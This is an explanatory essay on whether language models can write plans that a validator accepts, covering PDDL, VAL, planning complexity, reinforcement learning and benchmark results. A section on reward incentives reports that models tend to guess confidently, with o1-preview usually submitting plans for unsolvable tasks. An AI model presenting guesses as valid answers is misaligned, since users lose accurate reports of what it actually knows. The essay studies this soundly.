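# Can language models produce plans that can be checked, or only likely text?

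## What makes a plan checkable, and what makes it warranted?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far, and the software running it draws one according to those probabilities. Most of the strongest current systems are reasoning models, which are language models that developers have trained further to write a long working-out, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. This further training usually uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for outputs that score well.

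People ask language models for plans, such as delivery schedules, itineraries, and lists of commands for another program to carry out. Text can look like a plan without being one that works. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) distinguishes general planning knowledge, the kind found in "wedding plans" that nobody means to execute line by line, from the harder task of assembling that knowledge into steps that do not interfere with one another. An executable plan either works or fails, unlike a wedding plan, which can be more or less sensible. A short program can check whether an executable plan works, provided that someone has specified exactly what the actions do. Automated planning, a field of AI several decades older than language models, supplies the definitions.

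### What counts as a valid plan

The definition in Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, is the standard one. A planning task is a tuple Π = ⟨S, A, γ, s₀, G⟩, where

- S is a set of states, the ways the world can be;
- A is a set of actions;
- γ is a partial transition function, which takes a state and an action and returns the next state;
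- s₀ is the initial state;
- G is the set of goal states.

Because γ is a partial function, it has no value for some pairs of state and action. An action a is applicable in a state s if γ(s, a) has a value, and impossible in s otherwise. A plan is a sequence of actions a₁, …, a_T. It is executable if each action is applicable in the state produced by the previous ones, and valid if it is executable and the last state belongs to G. A task is solvable if it has at least one valid plan.

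A small example shows how this works. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, describe a truck that has to take a package from Paris to London. Let the truck and the package both start in Paris, with the package on the ground, and let a route join the two cities in both directions. Each state is a list of the facts that are true in it, and any fact missing from the list counts as false. Three kinds of action change the list:

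| Action | Preconditions | Facts added | Facts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| load in city X | truck at X; package at X | package in truck | package at X |
| drive from X to Y | truck at X; route from X to Y | truck at Y | truck at X |
| unload in city X | truck at X; package in truck | package at X | package in truck |

The goal is "package at London". Where the truck ends up does not matter. Here is the obvious plan, with the state after each step:

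| Step | Action | Truck | Package |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | | at Paris | at Paris |
| 1 | load in Paris | at Paris | in truck |
| 2 | drive from Paris to London | at London | in truck |
| 3 | unload in London | at London | at London |

Every precondition holds when its turn comes, and the final state contains the goal, so the plan is valid.

If the drive comes before the load, the plan fails at step 2. Driving from Paris to London is applicable, since the truck is in Paris and a route exists, but it leaves the truck in London and the package on the ground in Paris. The next action, "load in Paris", requires the truck to be in Paris, so the transition function is undefined here and whatever step 3 would have done is irrelevant. Changing the step to "load in London" does not help, because the package is still in Paris.

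A plan can be invalid even if every step is executable. For example, "load in Paris, drive from Paris to London" leaves the package in the truck. The opposite error, reaching the goal despite an impossible step, is easier to miss. In the plan "unload in Paris, load in Paris, drive from Paris to London, unload in London", the first step is impossible because the truck is empty. A simulator that skipped impossible steps would still finish with the package in London, and anyone who looked only at the outcome would count the plan as a success. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues object to much of the evidence on planning by AI agents because a run may reach its goal after an illegal step, and one cannot detect this from an end-to-end success rate. They treat any inapplicable action as fatal, reasoning that in a deployed system it would be unsafe, illegal or physically impossible.

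Such errors are easy to miss in prose. In the sketch by Corrêa and colleagues, the plan begins by loading a package that is already in the truck, and few readers would notice. Under the rules in the table above, "load in Paris" would fail at once, because a package must be on the ground to be loaded.

### PDDL and the validator

Planning researchers write tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language, PDDL, which its designers proposed as a community standard in 1998. A PDDL task comes in two files. The domain file defines the types of object, the relations that can hold between them, and the actions. The task file lists the particular objects, the initial state and the goal. The drive action might look like this:

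```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?t - truck ?x ?y - city)
  :precondition (and (at ?t ?x) (route ?x ?y))
  :effect (and (at ?t ?y) (not (at ?t ?x))))
```

The question marks introduce variables. Replacing the variables with a particular truck, Paris and London gives the concrete action in the example, and the same four lines work for any number of trucks and cities.

Once researchers had agreed on what PDDL means, a program could check plans written for it. Howey and Long (2003), in *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1*, say this agreement made their validator, VAL, possible. VAL takes the domain file, the task file and a plan, and for simple tasks like this one it does what the trace above did by hand. It starts from the initial state, tests each action's preconditions, removes and adds the facts named in the action's effects, and tests the goal at the end. Howey, Long and Fox (2004),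 in *VAL*, report that the organizers of an international planning competition used it on several thousand plans. Howey, Long and Fox also extended VAL to handle quantities that change continuously, such as a battery's charge, and to suggest repairs for a flawed plan. VAL checks a plan the same way whether it comes from a language model, a person or a classical planner, a search program that finds plans for formal tasks without a language model.

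A checker is sound if it never accepts a wrong answer. A planning method is complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. Classical planners can guarantee both valid plans and completeness, although completeness assumes unlimited time and memory, and in practice every planner stops at some limit. Corrêa and colleagues point out that a language model on its own guarantees neither. To ensure validity, they ran every plan through VAL and discarded those that failed, which makes the remaining plans as trustworthy as VAL itself. Filtering cannot make the model complete, however, and a model's failure to find a valid plan is not by itself evidence that none exists.

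VAL is not perfectly reliable. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found that VAL could treat two different facts as the same if the names of their objects ran together into the same string of letters. For example, it could not distinguish a relation between objects called OA and OB from the same relation between O and AOB. They used this bug to build tasks on which VAL accepted an incorrect plan, and they also found valid plans that VAL rejected. These bugs are unlikely to matter for a simple task like delivering a package by truck, but they mean that VAL's acceptance of a plan does not guarantee that the plan is valid. Abdulaziz and Lammich built a new validator with a machine-checked proof that it accepts a plan if and only if the task is well formed and the plan is valid. The proof does not cover the part of the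 program that reads the files, and it assumes a formal definition of what PDDL means. Howey and colleagues had already noted that a proof of a planner's soundness likewise holds only relative to its authors' formulation of the language. Still, inspecting one small program and one definition is far easier than inspecting every plan, or everything that produces plans.

### Why checking is easier than deciding

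Checking a plan by replaying it takes time proportional to the plan's length, because each step requires looking at only a few facts and changing a few others.

Deciding whether any plan exists is a different problem. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that it is PSPACE-complete for tasks of the kind described here. (STRIPS is an early planning system, and PDDL inherited its way of writing actions.) PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, with no limit on time. "Complete" means that the problem belongs to this class and is at least as hard as any other problem in it, so a fast general method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE. Complexity theorists assume that no such method exists, though Bylander noted that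 nobody had proved this.

Deciding whether a plan exists takes only modest memory, even though the plan itself can be far too long to store. With n facts that can each be true or false, there are 2ⁿ possible states. A shortest plan never visits a state twice, so it has fewer than 2ⁿ steps, but for n = 100 that limit is about 10³⁰. Bylander's procedure never writes the plan down. To check whether state B can be reached from state A in at most N steps, it goes through every possible halfway state C and checks whether C can be reached from A in N/2 steps and B from C in N/2 steps. It splits each of those checks in half in the same way. A hundred halvings reduce 2¹⁰⁰ steps to one, and the computer has to remember only one halfway state per halving, a few kilobytes in total. The procedure can take extremely long, however, because it may have to try all 2¹⁰⁰ candidates at every level.

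Bylander proved the other half of the result, that planning is as hard as any problem in PSPACE, by turning each possible move of a computer with limited memory into a planning action. Deciding whether a plan exists then amounts to deciding how an arbitrary computation on such a computer ends. The result holds even if no action has more than two preconditions and two effects. Deciding whether there is a plan of at most k steps, which anyone who wants the shortest plan has to do, is just as hard in general.

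All of this concerns the worst case. A firm with ten trucks, a hundred packages and fifty cities has a task with roughly 10¹⁹⁵ states, but if routes connect all the cities, any dispatcher can find a valid plan by delivering the packages one at a time. Bylander also showed that a slightly modified version of the blocks world, a popular test in which an arm restacks toy blocks, is easy in this sense, because the arm can always put every block on the table and build the goal from there. So a particular request may be easy even though planning is PSPACE-complete, and success in easy domains is therefore weak evidence of the ability to plan in general.

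Longer plans take longer to check, and a plan may be exponentially longer than the task. Where a plan of reasonable length exists, checking is clearly easier than deciding, as *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) illustrates. They studied tasks in which every action has a single precondition and a single effect, and looked for the one whose shortest plan is longest. With six true-or-false variables, they found a task that needs 39 actions. A computer can replay those actions and search all 64 states for a shortcut in a moment. Proving that no six-variable task of this kind needs more than 39 actions took about two weeks on one processor core. With seven variables, they found a task that needs 50 actions but could not prove that 50 is the maximum.

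A valid plan shows that a plan exists. Replaying one sequence of actions cannot show that there is no plan, or no shorter plan, because those claims are about every possible sequence. Planners can sometimes support such claims with certificates, which are pieces of evidence that a small program can check.

### From valid to warranted

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), Stephen Toulmin proposed a vocabulary for describing how a claim is supported. Verheij (2009), in *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence*, explains it with Toulmin's own example, the claim that Harry is a British subject. The grounds, which Toulmin at first called data, are that Harry was born in Bermuda. The warrant connects the grounds to the claim, and here it is that a man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject. The statutes on nationality are the warrant's backing. Rebuttals are possible exceptions,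 since Harry's parents may have been aliens, or he may have become an American. Because of these exceptions, the claim should carry a qualifier such as "presumably". Hitchcock (2002), in *Toulmin's Warrants*, insists that a warrant is a general rule that licenses the step from grounds to claim, not an extra premise. The same rule would license the same step for anyone else born in Bermuda.

The truck plan fits this scheme closely. The claim is that loading, driving and unloading will put the package in London. The grounds are the facts of the initial state. The rules in the table of actions are the warrants, because they hold for any city and not just for this trip. Their backing is whatever reason people have to believe that real trucks behave this way, and a flat tyre would be a rebuttal.

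VAL checks the step from grounds to claim. The rules of the formal task have no exceptions, so the claim follows with certainty and needs no qualifier such as "presumably". It is like the conclusion of a deductively valid argument, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) explains, must be true if the premises are. Whether the premises are true is a separate question. For plans, it is therefore useful to define "warrant" more broadly than Toulmin did, as support that another party can check without trusting whoever wrote the plan. A validator provides such support only for the claim that the steps work. A reader may also want support for the claims that somebody has ruled out the alternatives, that the plan's assumptions are stated, and that the formal task matches the real one.

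The plan "load in Paris, unload in Paris, load in Paris, drive from Paris to London, unload in London" is valid, and VAL would accept it, but its first two steps accomplish nothing. That is acceptable in satisficing planning, where any valid plan will do, but not in optimal planning, which requires a shortest one. No valid plan is shorter than the three-step "load, drive, unload", because only loading gets the package off the ground in Paris, only driving gets the truck to London, and only unloading puts the package down there. Anyone can check that argument, and in a harder case it might take the form of a proof in Lean, a language with its own proof checker. But the argument is not part of the plan, so someone who receives only the words "load, drive, unload" cannot tell whether the planner went through it. The argument also covers only the actions in the table, so it does not rule out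 a cheaper way of sending the package by rail, since the task contains no trains.

The assumptions are easier to overlook. No road crosses the Channel, so a truck going from Paris to London has to take a ferry or a shuttle train through the tunnel. The fact "route from Paris to London" therefore holds in practice only if there is a booking, customs papers and a driver with enough legal hours left. The plan is valid in the formal task even if nobody has arranged these things. If the plan listed a booked crossing and cleared customs as assumptions, a dispatcher could confirm both before the truck left.

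Even with a full list of assumptions, the formal task may be the wrong one. Suppose that the customer wanted the package by Friday noon, or lives in London, Ontario. The plan could then achieve the goal specified in the files without meeting the customer's request. VAL cannot catch this because it reads only the files. Even specialists sometimes write formal tasks incorrectly. *Verifinsta* (Grundke, Röger and Helmert, 2026) presents a method for testing whether a planning task belongs to its intended domain, and the method found inconsistencies in the benchmarks of an international planning competition.

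A plan can also be valid by luck. The truck example has six concrete actions: loading and unloading in either city, and driving in either direction. That makes 216 sequences of three actions, exactly one of which is valid. Someone who chose the actions by rolling a die would find it once in 216 tries on average, and VAL would be right to accept it because the package would arrive. Kambhampati argued in 2024 that finding a shortcut to the answer is not reasoning unless one can also establish that the hunch is correct, and he proposed leaving that job to an external verifier. On his account, others can have good reason to carry out a guessed plan because it has passed the check. But rolling a die would almost never produce a valid plan for ten trucks and a hundred packages, and one accepted plan doesn't show whether a planner is guessing in this way or could handle the larger problem. Telling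 the two apart requires testing the planner on many new tasks and counting how often its plans pass.

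## Does training on likely text limit a model to likely text?

The software that runs a language model picks each token at random, using odds set by training. Pretraining, the first stage, adjusts those odds so that the model better predicts existing text, most of it written by people. Several sceptics argue from this that a model can produce only likely text, so any valid plan it writes is either a copy or the result of luck.

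### What pretraining rewards

The probability that a model gives to a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it:

p̂(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p̂(w₁) × p̂(w₂ | w₁) × … × p̂(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

Suppose that after "load in Paris," a model gives "drive" a probability of 0.8, then "to" 0.9, then "London" 0.5. The continuation "drive to London" has a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.36.

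Pretraining adjusts the network to lower its loss, which *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives as the average of −log p̂(x) over texts x from the training data, where p̂(x) is the probability the model gives x. With natural logarithms, a text given a probability of 0.36 adds about 1.0 to the loss, and one given 0.01 adds 4.6. The average is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the training data. If one delivery schedule in ten omits unloading the package, a perfectly trained model also omits it one time in ten, because the loss doesn't depend on whether the package arrives.

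Any probability distribution over texts can be written as a product of next-token probabilities, including one that gives all its probability to valid plans. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) therefore see little significance in describing models as autocomplete, and point out that people also speak one word at a time. But they set aside the question of computation. A distribution over valid plans may exist mathematically even if no network of practical size can compute its next-token probabilities.

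### What reinforcement learning changes

After pretraining, developers can train a model on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model produces several answers to a task, and the program gives each one a reward, which might be 1 if the plan validator VAL accepts a plan and 0 if it doesn't. Training then makes the higher-scoring answers more probable and the others less probable. The aim is to maximize the average reward of the model's answers, regardless of how common such answers are in human writing.

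Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model. With a penalty of strength β, the best possible policy has a simple form:

π(y | x) ∝ p̂(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Suppose one in a hundred of the pretrained model's plans for some task is valid, and β is 0.1. The formula multiplies the weight of every valid plan by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so valid plans receive more than 99% of the probability. "Likely" now refers to probability under the trained policy, so a plan that was rare in human writing can be nearly certain.

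This is the best possible policy, and training may not reach it. If the pretrained model wrote a valid plan once in a billion attempts, training would almost never produce one to reward. Success on the training tasks also does not guarantee success on new ones. If the reward depends only on the answer, training does not directly reward sound reasoning.

### The retrieval argument

In 2024, Kambhampati called language models "n-gram models on steroids". An n-gram model predicts each word from the n − 1 words before it, using counts of what followed those words in its training text. He argues that language models reconstruct text word by word from an inexact memory, which he calls universal approximate retrieval, and recombine the pieces. As evidence, he cited tests in which his group replaced the names in planning tasks with arbitrary ones, a method called obfuscation. The success rate of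 GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, fell steeply, while classical planners could still solve the renamed tasks.

Obfuscation is a good test because it changes a task's wording without changing which plans are valid. But the result is evidence about GPT-4, not about every model that could be trained the same way.

The comparison with n-grams is also loose. Kambhampati describes GPT-3.5 as roughly a 3,001-gram model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible 3,000-token contexts has more than 14,000 digits. Almost none occur in any training data, so the probabilities can't come from counting which tokens follow each context. The network has to compute probabilities for contexts it has never encountered.

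In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They identified "features", patterns of activity that correspond to recognizable concepts, and tested them by switching them on or off. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and answered Austin. When the researchers replaced those features with features for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. This would not have happened if the model had only memorized a link between Dallas and Austin, although the researchers found that it also used such a shortcut alongside the two-step route from Dallas to Texas to Austin.

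The model used both memory and computation to add. For 36 + 59, one pathway estimated the sum while another looked up the last digit that 6 and 9 produce, and the two combined to give 95. The lookup is retrieval in the ordinary sense, but the same feature also helped the model predict the year in a journal citation and the end time of an astronomical measurement, though neither text contained an explicit addition problem. The method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, so these examples are selected successes.

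Stronger evidence against retrieval comes from problems that had no written solution to retrieve. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) notes that a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in a single attempt in May 2026. The model may well have recombined familiar pieces, as a defender of the retrieval view can argue. But if approximate retrieval can produce new and correct proofs, we can't predict that a model will fail on new problems just because it works by approximate retrieval.

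Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* that models generate candidate explanations but do not test them against reality unless someone attaches another system that does. They say a model answers "Neil Armstrong" when asked who was first on the Moon because that is the most common continuation in its training text. This account fits pretraining better than reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's probabilities partly by whether its past answers were correct. But they are right that without an attached system, nothing outside the model checks a new answer as the model generates it, however good the training was.

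### The fixed amount of work per token

Kambhampati and his collaborators have also argued that a system which takes constant time to produce each token cannot be doing principled reasoning on its own. Some planning tasks are much harder than others, yet the network does much the same amount of computation for the first token of every answer. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed number of layers. Longer inputs add computation within each layer but don't add layers, so the number of operations the network can perform in sequence to produce a token stays the same.

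The limit is real for a model that has to answer at once. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, studied what happens when a transformer may write intermediate tokens first and read them back. What it can compute depends on how many it writes, relative to the input length n:

| Intermediate tokens | What transformers can compute |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC⁰, the class that circuits of fixed depth can solve |
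| about log n | slightly more at most: problems solvable with memory proportional to log n |
| proportional to n | the result of running any finite-state machine on the input |
| up to a fixed power of n | exactly P, the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

A finite-state machine reads its input one symbol at a time and tracks which of a fixed number of states it is in. Replaying a plan works the same way, because the facts that are currently true make up the state and each action changes it. A transformer can replay a plan one small update at a time if it writes out the state after every action, as in the table that traced the truck plan, but it has to fit the whole replay into its layers if it must give a verdict immediately. For some finite-state machines, no fixed number of layers is enough once the input is long, assuming that TC⁰ is smaller than a class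 called NC¹, as complexity theorists generally believe.

The same difference appears in practice when models count letters. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and told it to give only the number. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on the same pretrained network, spelled the word out letter by letter, kept a tally and reached the correct answer, 1.

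For their positive results, Merrill and Sabharwal assume an idealized form of attention (the mechanism by which a transformer reads earlier tokens), a small change to the standard design, and numerical precision that grows slowly with the length of the text. They prove that suitable network settings exist, but not that training finds them. They also warn that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps may take too much computation to be practical.

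Later work has extended the earlier results without overturning them. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without intermediate tokens inside TC⁰, while an unlimited number of intermediate tokens lets them simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarizes a result by Li and colleagues showing that, with written steps, a transformer of constant depth and finite precision can solve inherently serial problems that would otherwise need many more layers.

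The constant-time argument holds for a single token but not for a model that writes many of them, just as a computer can run long computations even though its processor does a bounded amount of work at each tick of its clock. The model still faces a limit that applies to every computer. Deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, so unless P equals PSPACE, no model can settle every case by writing a number of tokens polynomial in the size of the problem.

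### Do errors compound?

Another worry is that errors accumulate when a model works through many steps. Suppose a plan takes 200 steps and a model gets each one right with probability 0.99. If errors are independent and a single error ruins the plan, the chance of success is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. For 1,000 steps, it is about 0.004%. On this argument, even a model that is very good at single steps will usually fail at long plans.

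The arithmetic is correct, but both assumptions can fail. Errors need not be independent. For example, a model might misread a rule in one task out of five, get 5% of the steps wrong in those tasks, and make no mistakes in the rest. It would get 99% of steps right on average and complete about 80% of the tasks without error.

The more important assumption is that errors are permanent. Suppose that each step still has a 0.01 chance of throwing a correct working-out off course, but that the model then has a 0.2 chance of correcting the mistake at each further step. The probability of being on course settles at 0.2/(0.2 + 0.01), or about 95%, and is the same after 2,000 steps as after 200.

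Reinforcement learning can encourage such repairs. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a model that makes a mistake and then corrects it gets the same reward as one that makes no mistakes. Pretraining text contains fewer examples of repairs to imitate, because people usually delete their false starts before publishing.

A model can also make correct steps wrong when it tries to fix them. If false alarms spoiled a further 5% of correct steps in the example above, the 95% would fall to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.06), or about 77%. In two 2023 studies, Kambhampati's group found that asking models to verify their own solutions made the results worse, because the models both accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones. Repair also doesn't help once an action is irreversible. A model can cross out a bad step in its working-out, but if a truck has already left without the package, it has to drive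 back.

### Preparing later words in advance

Pretraining does not prevent a transformer from planning ahead in a sentence, even though it outputs only the next token. When the transformer predicts a token, it uses its internal activity at earlier tokens, so training adjusts that earlier activity partly for its effect on later predictions.

Lindsey and colleagues looked for such preparation in rhyming couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began, although the researchers had guessed that the model wrote such lines word by word without much forethought. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model ended the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. When they inserted a feature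 for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model does not always plan or because their tools missed some features.

Follow-up studies differ on how common this is. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 openly available models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Altering the internal activity at the end of the first line changed both the rhyme and the words before it, and the paper concluded that implicit planning is universal. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) reported a narrower result from copying in the line-break activity of a run with a different rhyme. This switched the rhyme in up to 63% of samples in Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, but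 had almost no effect in the other models, even though information about the coming rhyme was present at the line break.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as planning. Most of Ma and Rui's models relied on the last word of the first line, and looking back at the word to rhyme with requires no plan. The interventions by Maar and colleagues often acted on that same word, so the change of rhyme alone is weak evidence of planning. They found stronger evidence in a second test, where they removed the first line and the final word of the second, and asked the model to complete what was left. It chose a word with the original rhyme more often than expected by chance, so the middle of the line must already have been leading towards that rhyme.

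Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard for planning: an internal representation of a later word must cause both that word and the earlier words that lead up to it. Their simplest case was the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", where choosing "an" over "a" depends on already representing "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3, a family of open models, usually chose "an" when it was needed, but did so less often when the researchers suppressed the features for the coming noun. The smallest versions always chose "a". In couplets, even the larger versions seldom planned far ahead. Next-token training can therefore produce a model that prepares later words, but the evidence covers planning over a few words in small or older models, not plans with 200 steps.

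### Why guessing pays

The training objective has a clearer effect on a model's output when the training text does not contain the answer. If the text mentions thousands of birthdays but not a particular person's, a pretrained model learns that a date follows "was born on", but not which date. It picks one at random and is wrong about 364 times in 365. Kalai and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every training text is true. The proof assumes that the facts follow no pattern and that the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its data. It does not apply to spelling, which follows patterns, or to national capitals, which the data repeat many times.

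Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but the usual grading discourages it. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with a probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing is better than admitting ignorance even when p is tiny. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined in 2025, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave only partial credit. On a test of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini, but it got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

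A penalty for wrong answers can make guessing worse than declining to answer. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, a guess with probability p of being right earns p − 3(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p is above 0.75. Kalai and colleagues stated such rules in the prompt to four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but with penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four still scored below zero and would have done better by never answering. Training can also discourage guessing. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which "I don't know" earned a reward of its own. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

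The same incentive applies to plans. If the reward is 1 for a plan that VAL accepts and 0 otherwise, an invalid plan scores the same as a report of failure, so the model does best by always submitting a plan, even for a task that has no solution. Developers can remove this incentive by including unsolvable tasks and rewarding the model for recognizing them.

How a model was trained helps predict when it will guess, but does not show whether a given plan is valid. Likely text can be correct, and reinforcement learning can raise the probability that a model writes correct text. But even a model trained with a validator was rewarded for its plans on other tasks, so its next plan still needs to be checked.

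## How often do models' plans pass a validator?

Since 2022, researchers have given language models planning tasks and counted how many of the models' plans a validator accepts. The results have changed so much that a success rate means little without the date and the name of the model.

### PlanBench and the early failures

Many early claims about planning by language models were based on common-sense tasks, where a model can do well by recalling how people usually do things. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues, 2023) instead uses tasks from planning competitions, so that a program can check the answers. Its best-known test set has 600 tasks in Blocksworld, the block-stacking domain, with three to five blocks each. The shortest plan for each task has between 2 and 16 steps.

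The prompt lists the actions and their restrictions in plain English, gives one solved example and ends with a new task. A program translates the model's answer into formal actions for the validator, and any valid plan counts, even if it has unnecessary steps. In one task, GPT-4 had to put an orange block on a red one. It cleared a yellow block off the orange one, as required, but also moved the red block to the table unnecessarily. The plan passed with six steps, although four would have been enough.

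In 2023, GPT-4 wrote valid plans for 206 of the 600 tasks (34.3%), and InstructGPT-3, an older OpenAI model, for 41 (6.8%). When given a sequence of actions and asked only for the resulting state, GPT-4 was right 31.8% of the time. A model that so often gets the blocks' positions wrong is unlikely to choose the right moves. Scores rose slowly as models grew. By September 2024, the best model without reasoning training, Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B, had reached 62.6%.

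### What obfuscation tests

Words like "block", "stack" and "pick up" connect a task to a great deal of text about stacking things. A model could draw on that text instead of the rules in the prompt, and its plans would often be right anyway. Obfuscation removes that connection. The drive action from the truck example might become:

```
(:action k7qz
  :parameters (?a - w3 ?b ?c - p9)
  :precondition (and (m4x ?a ?b) (h2 ?b ?c))
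  :effect (and (m4x ?a ?c) (not (m4x ?a ?b))))
```

Only the names have changed, so if a model does worse on the renamed version, the structure of the task cannot be the reason.

PlanBench includes two disguised versions of Blocksworld: Mystery Blocksworld, which uses misleading words, and another that uses random strings. In tests by PlanBench's creators up to September 2024, every model without reasoning training solved fewer than 5% of the 600 Mystery Blocksworld tasks. GPT-4 solved 26 with an example and 1 without.

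To test whether the strange vocabulary was confusing a model that would otherwise plan well, the researchers gave GPT-4 the key for translating the disguised words back into Blocksworld. GPT-4 scored only 10%, though it should have done about as well as on the ordinary version if it could translate a task and then solve it.

### The first reasoning model

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, in September 2024. Within days, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested it in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024). The model solved 97.8% of the Blocksworld tasks, 52.8% of the Mystery tasks and 37.3% of the tasks with random strings, on which earlier models had scored zero.

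o1-preview did worse on larger tasks. On 110 ordinary Blocksworld tasks with 6 to 20 blocks, whose shortest plans have 20 to 40 steps, it solved 23.6%, mostly those that needed fewer than 28 steps. Compounding errors could explain the drop, but so could a limit on how much the model could write. Valmeekam and colleagues noticed that its use of reasoning tokens levelled off on harder tasks, and suspected that OpenAI had capped them in the preview. When they gave the model a task with no solution, it usually wrote a plan anyway.

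### Frontier models against competition planners

By 2026, tasks with five blocks were too easy to be a serious test. In the May 2026 version of their study, Corrêa and colleagues generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so the tasks could not have been in any model's training data. They were also far larger than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld and some plans of more than 1,000 steps.

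Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools, and a task counted as solved only if VAL accepted the plan. Three classical planners, LAMA, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, attempted the same tasks, with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each. LAMA is a common baseline in planning research, and the other two each won a track of the 2023 competition. The table shows how many tasks the strongest planner and two of the models solved.

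| Domain (45 tasks each) | What the plan has to do | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | restack blocks | 29 | 21 | 34 |
| Childsnack | make and serve sandwiches, respecting allergies | 23 | 38 | 44 |
| Floortile | paint a floor in a pattern with several robots | 21 | 10 | 25 |
| Miconic | take lift passengers to their floors | 45 | 35 | 36 |
| Rovers | collect samples and images with planetary rovers and transmit the data | 31 | 14 | 16 |
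| Sokoban | push boxes onto marked squares | 22 | 15 | 15 |
| Spanner | collect spanners and tighten nuts | 30 | 45 | 45 |
| Transport | deliver packages with several vehicles | 33 | 27 | 30 |
| **Total (360)** | | **234** | **205** | **245** |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than any of the planners. Its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, solved 233, just behind Scorpion Maidu and ahead of DecStar, which solved 227. GPT-5 was level with LAMA, which solved 204. The older reasoning models Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 solved 161 and 157.

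Of the 360 tasks, GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Corrêa and colleagues think the likely cause of GPT-5's improvement is its training for problems that require reasoning. GPT-4.1 was not a reasoning model, although OpenAI had been selling such models since o1. The tested versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 date from April and August 2025, and four months is too short for general progress to have caused a tenfold rise.

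Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Scorpion Maidu depends on the choice of domains. Gemini solved 45 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu across Blocksworld, Childsnack, Floortile and Spanner, and 34 fewer across the other four domains. A competition with more domains like Rovers would have had a different winner. The planners also have different strengths. DecStar solved 38 Spanner tasks to Scorpion Maidu's 30, and LAMA solved 34 Rovers tasks. Someone who knew in advance which of the three planners to use in each domain would have solved 253 tasks, eight more than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

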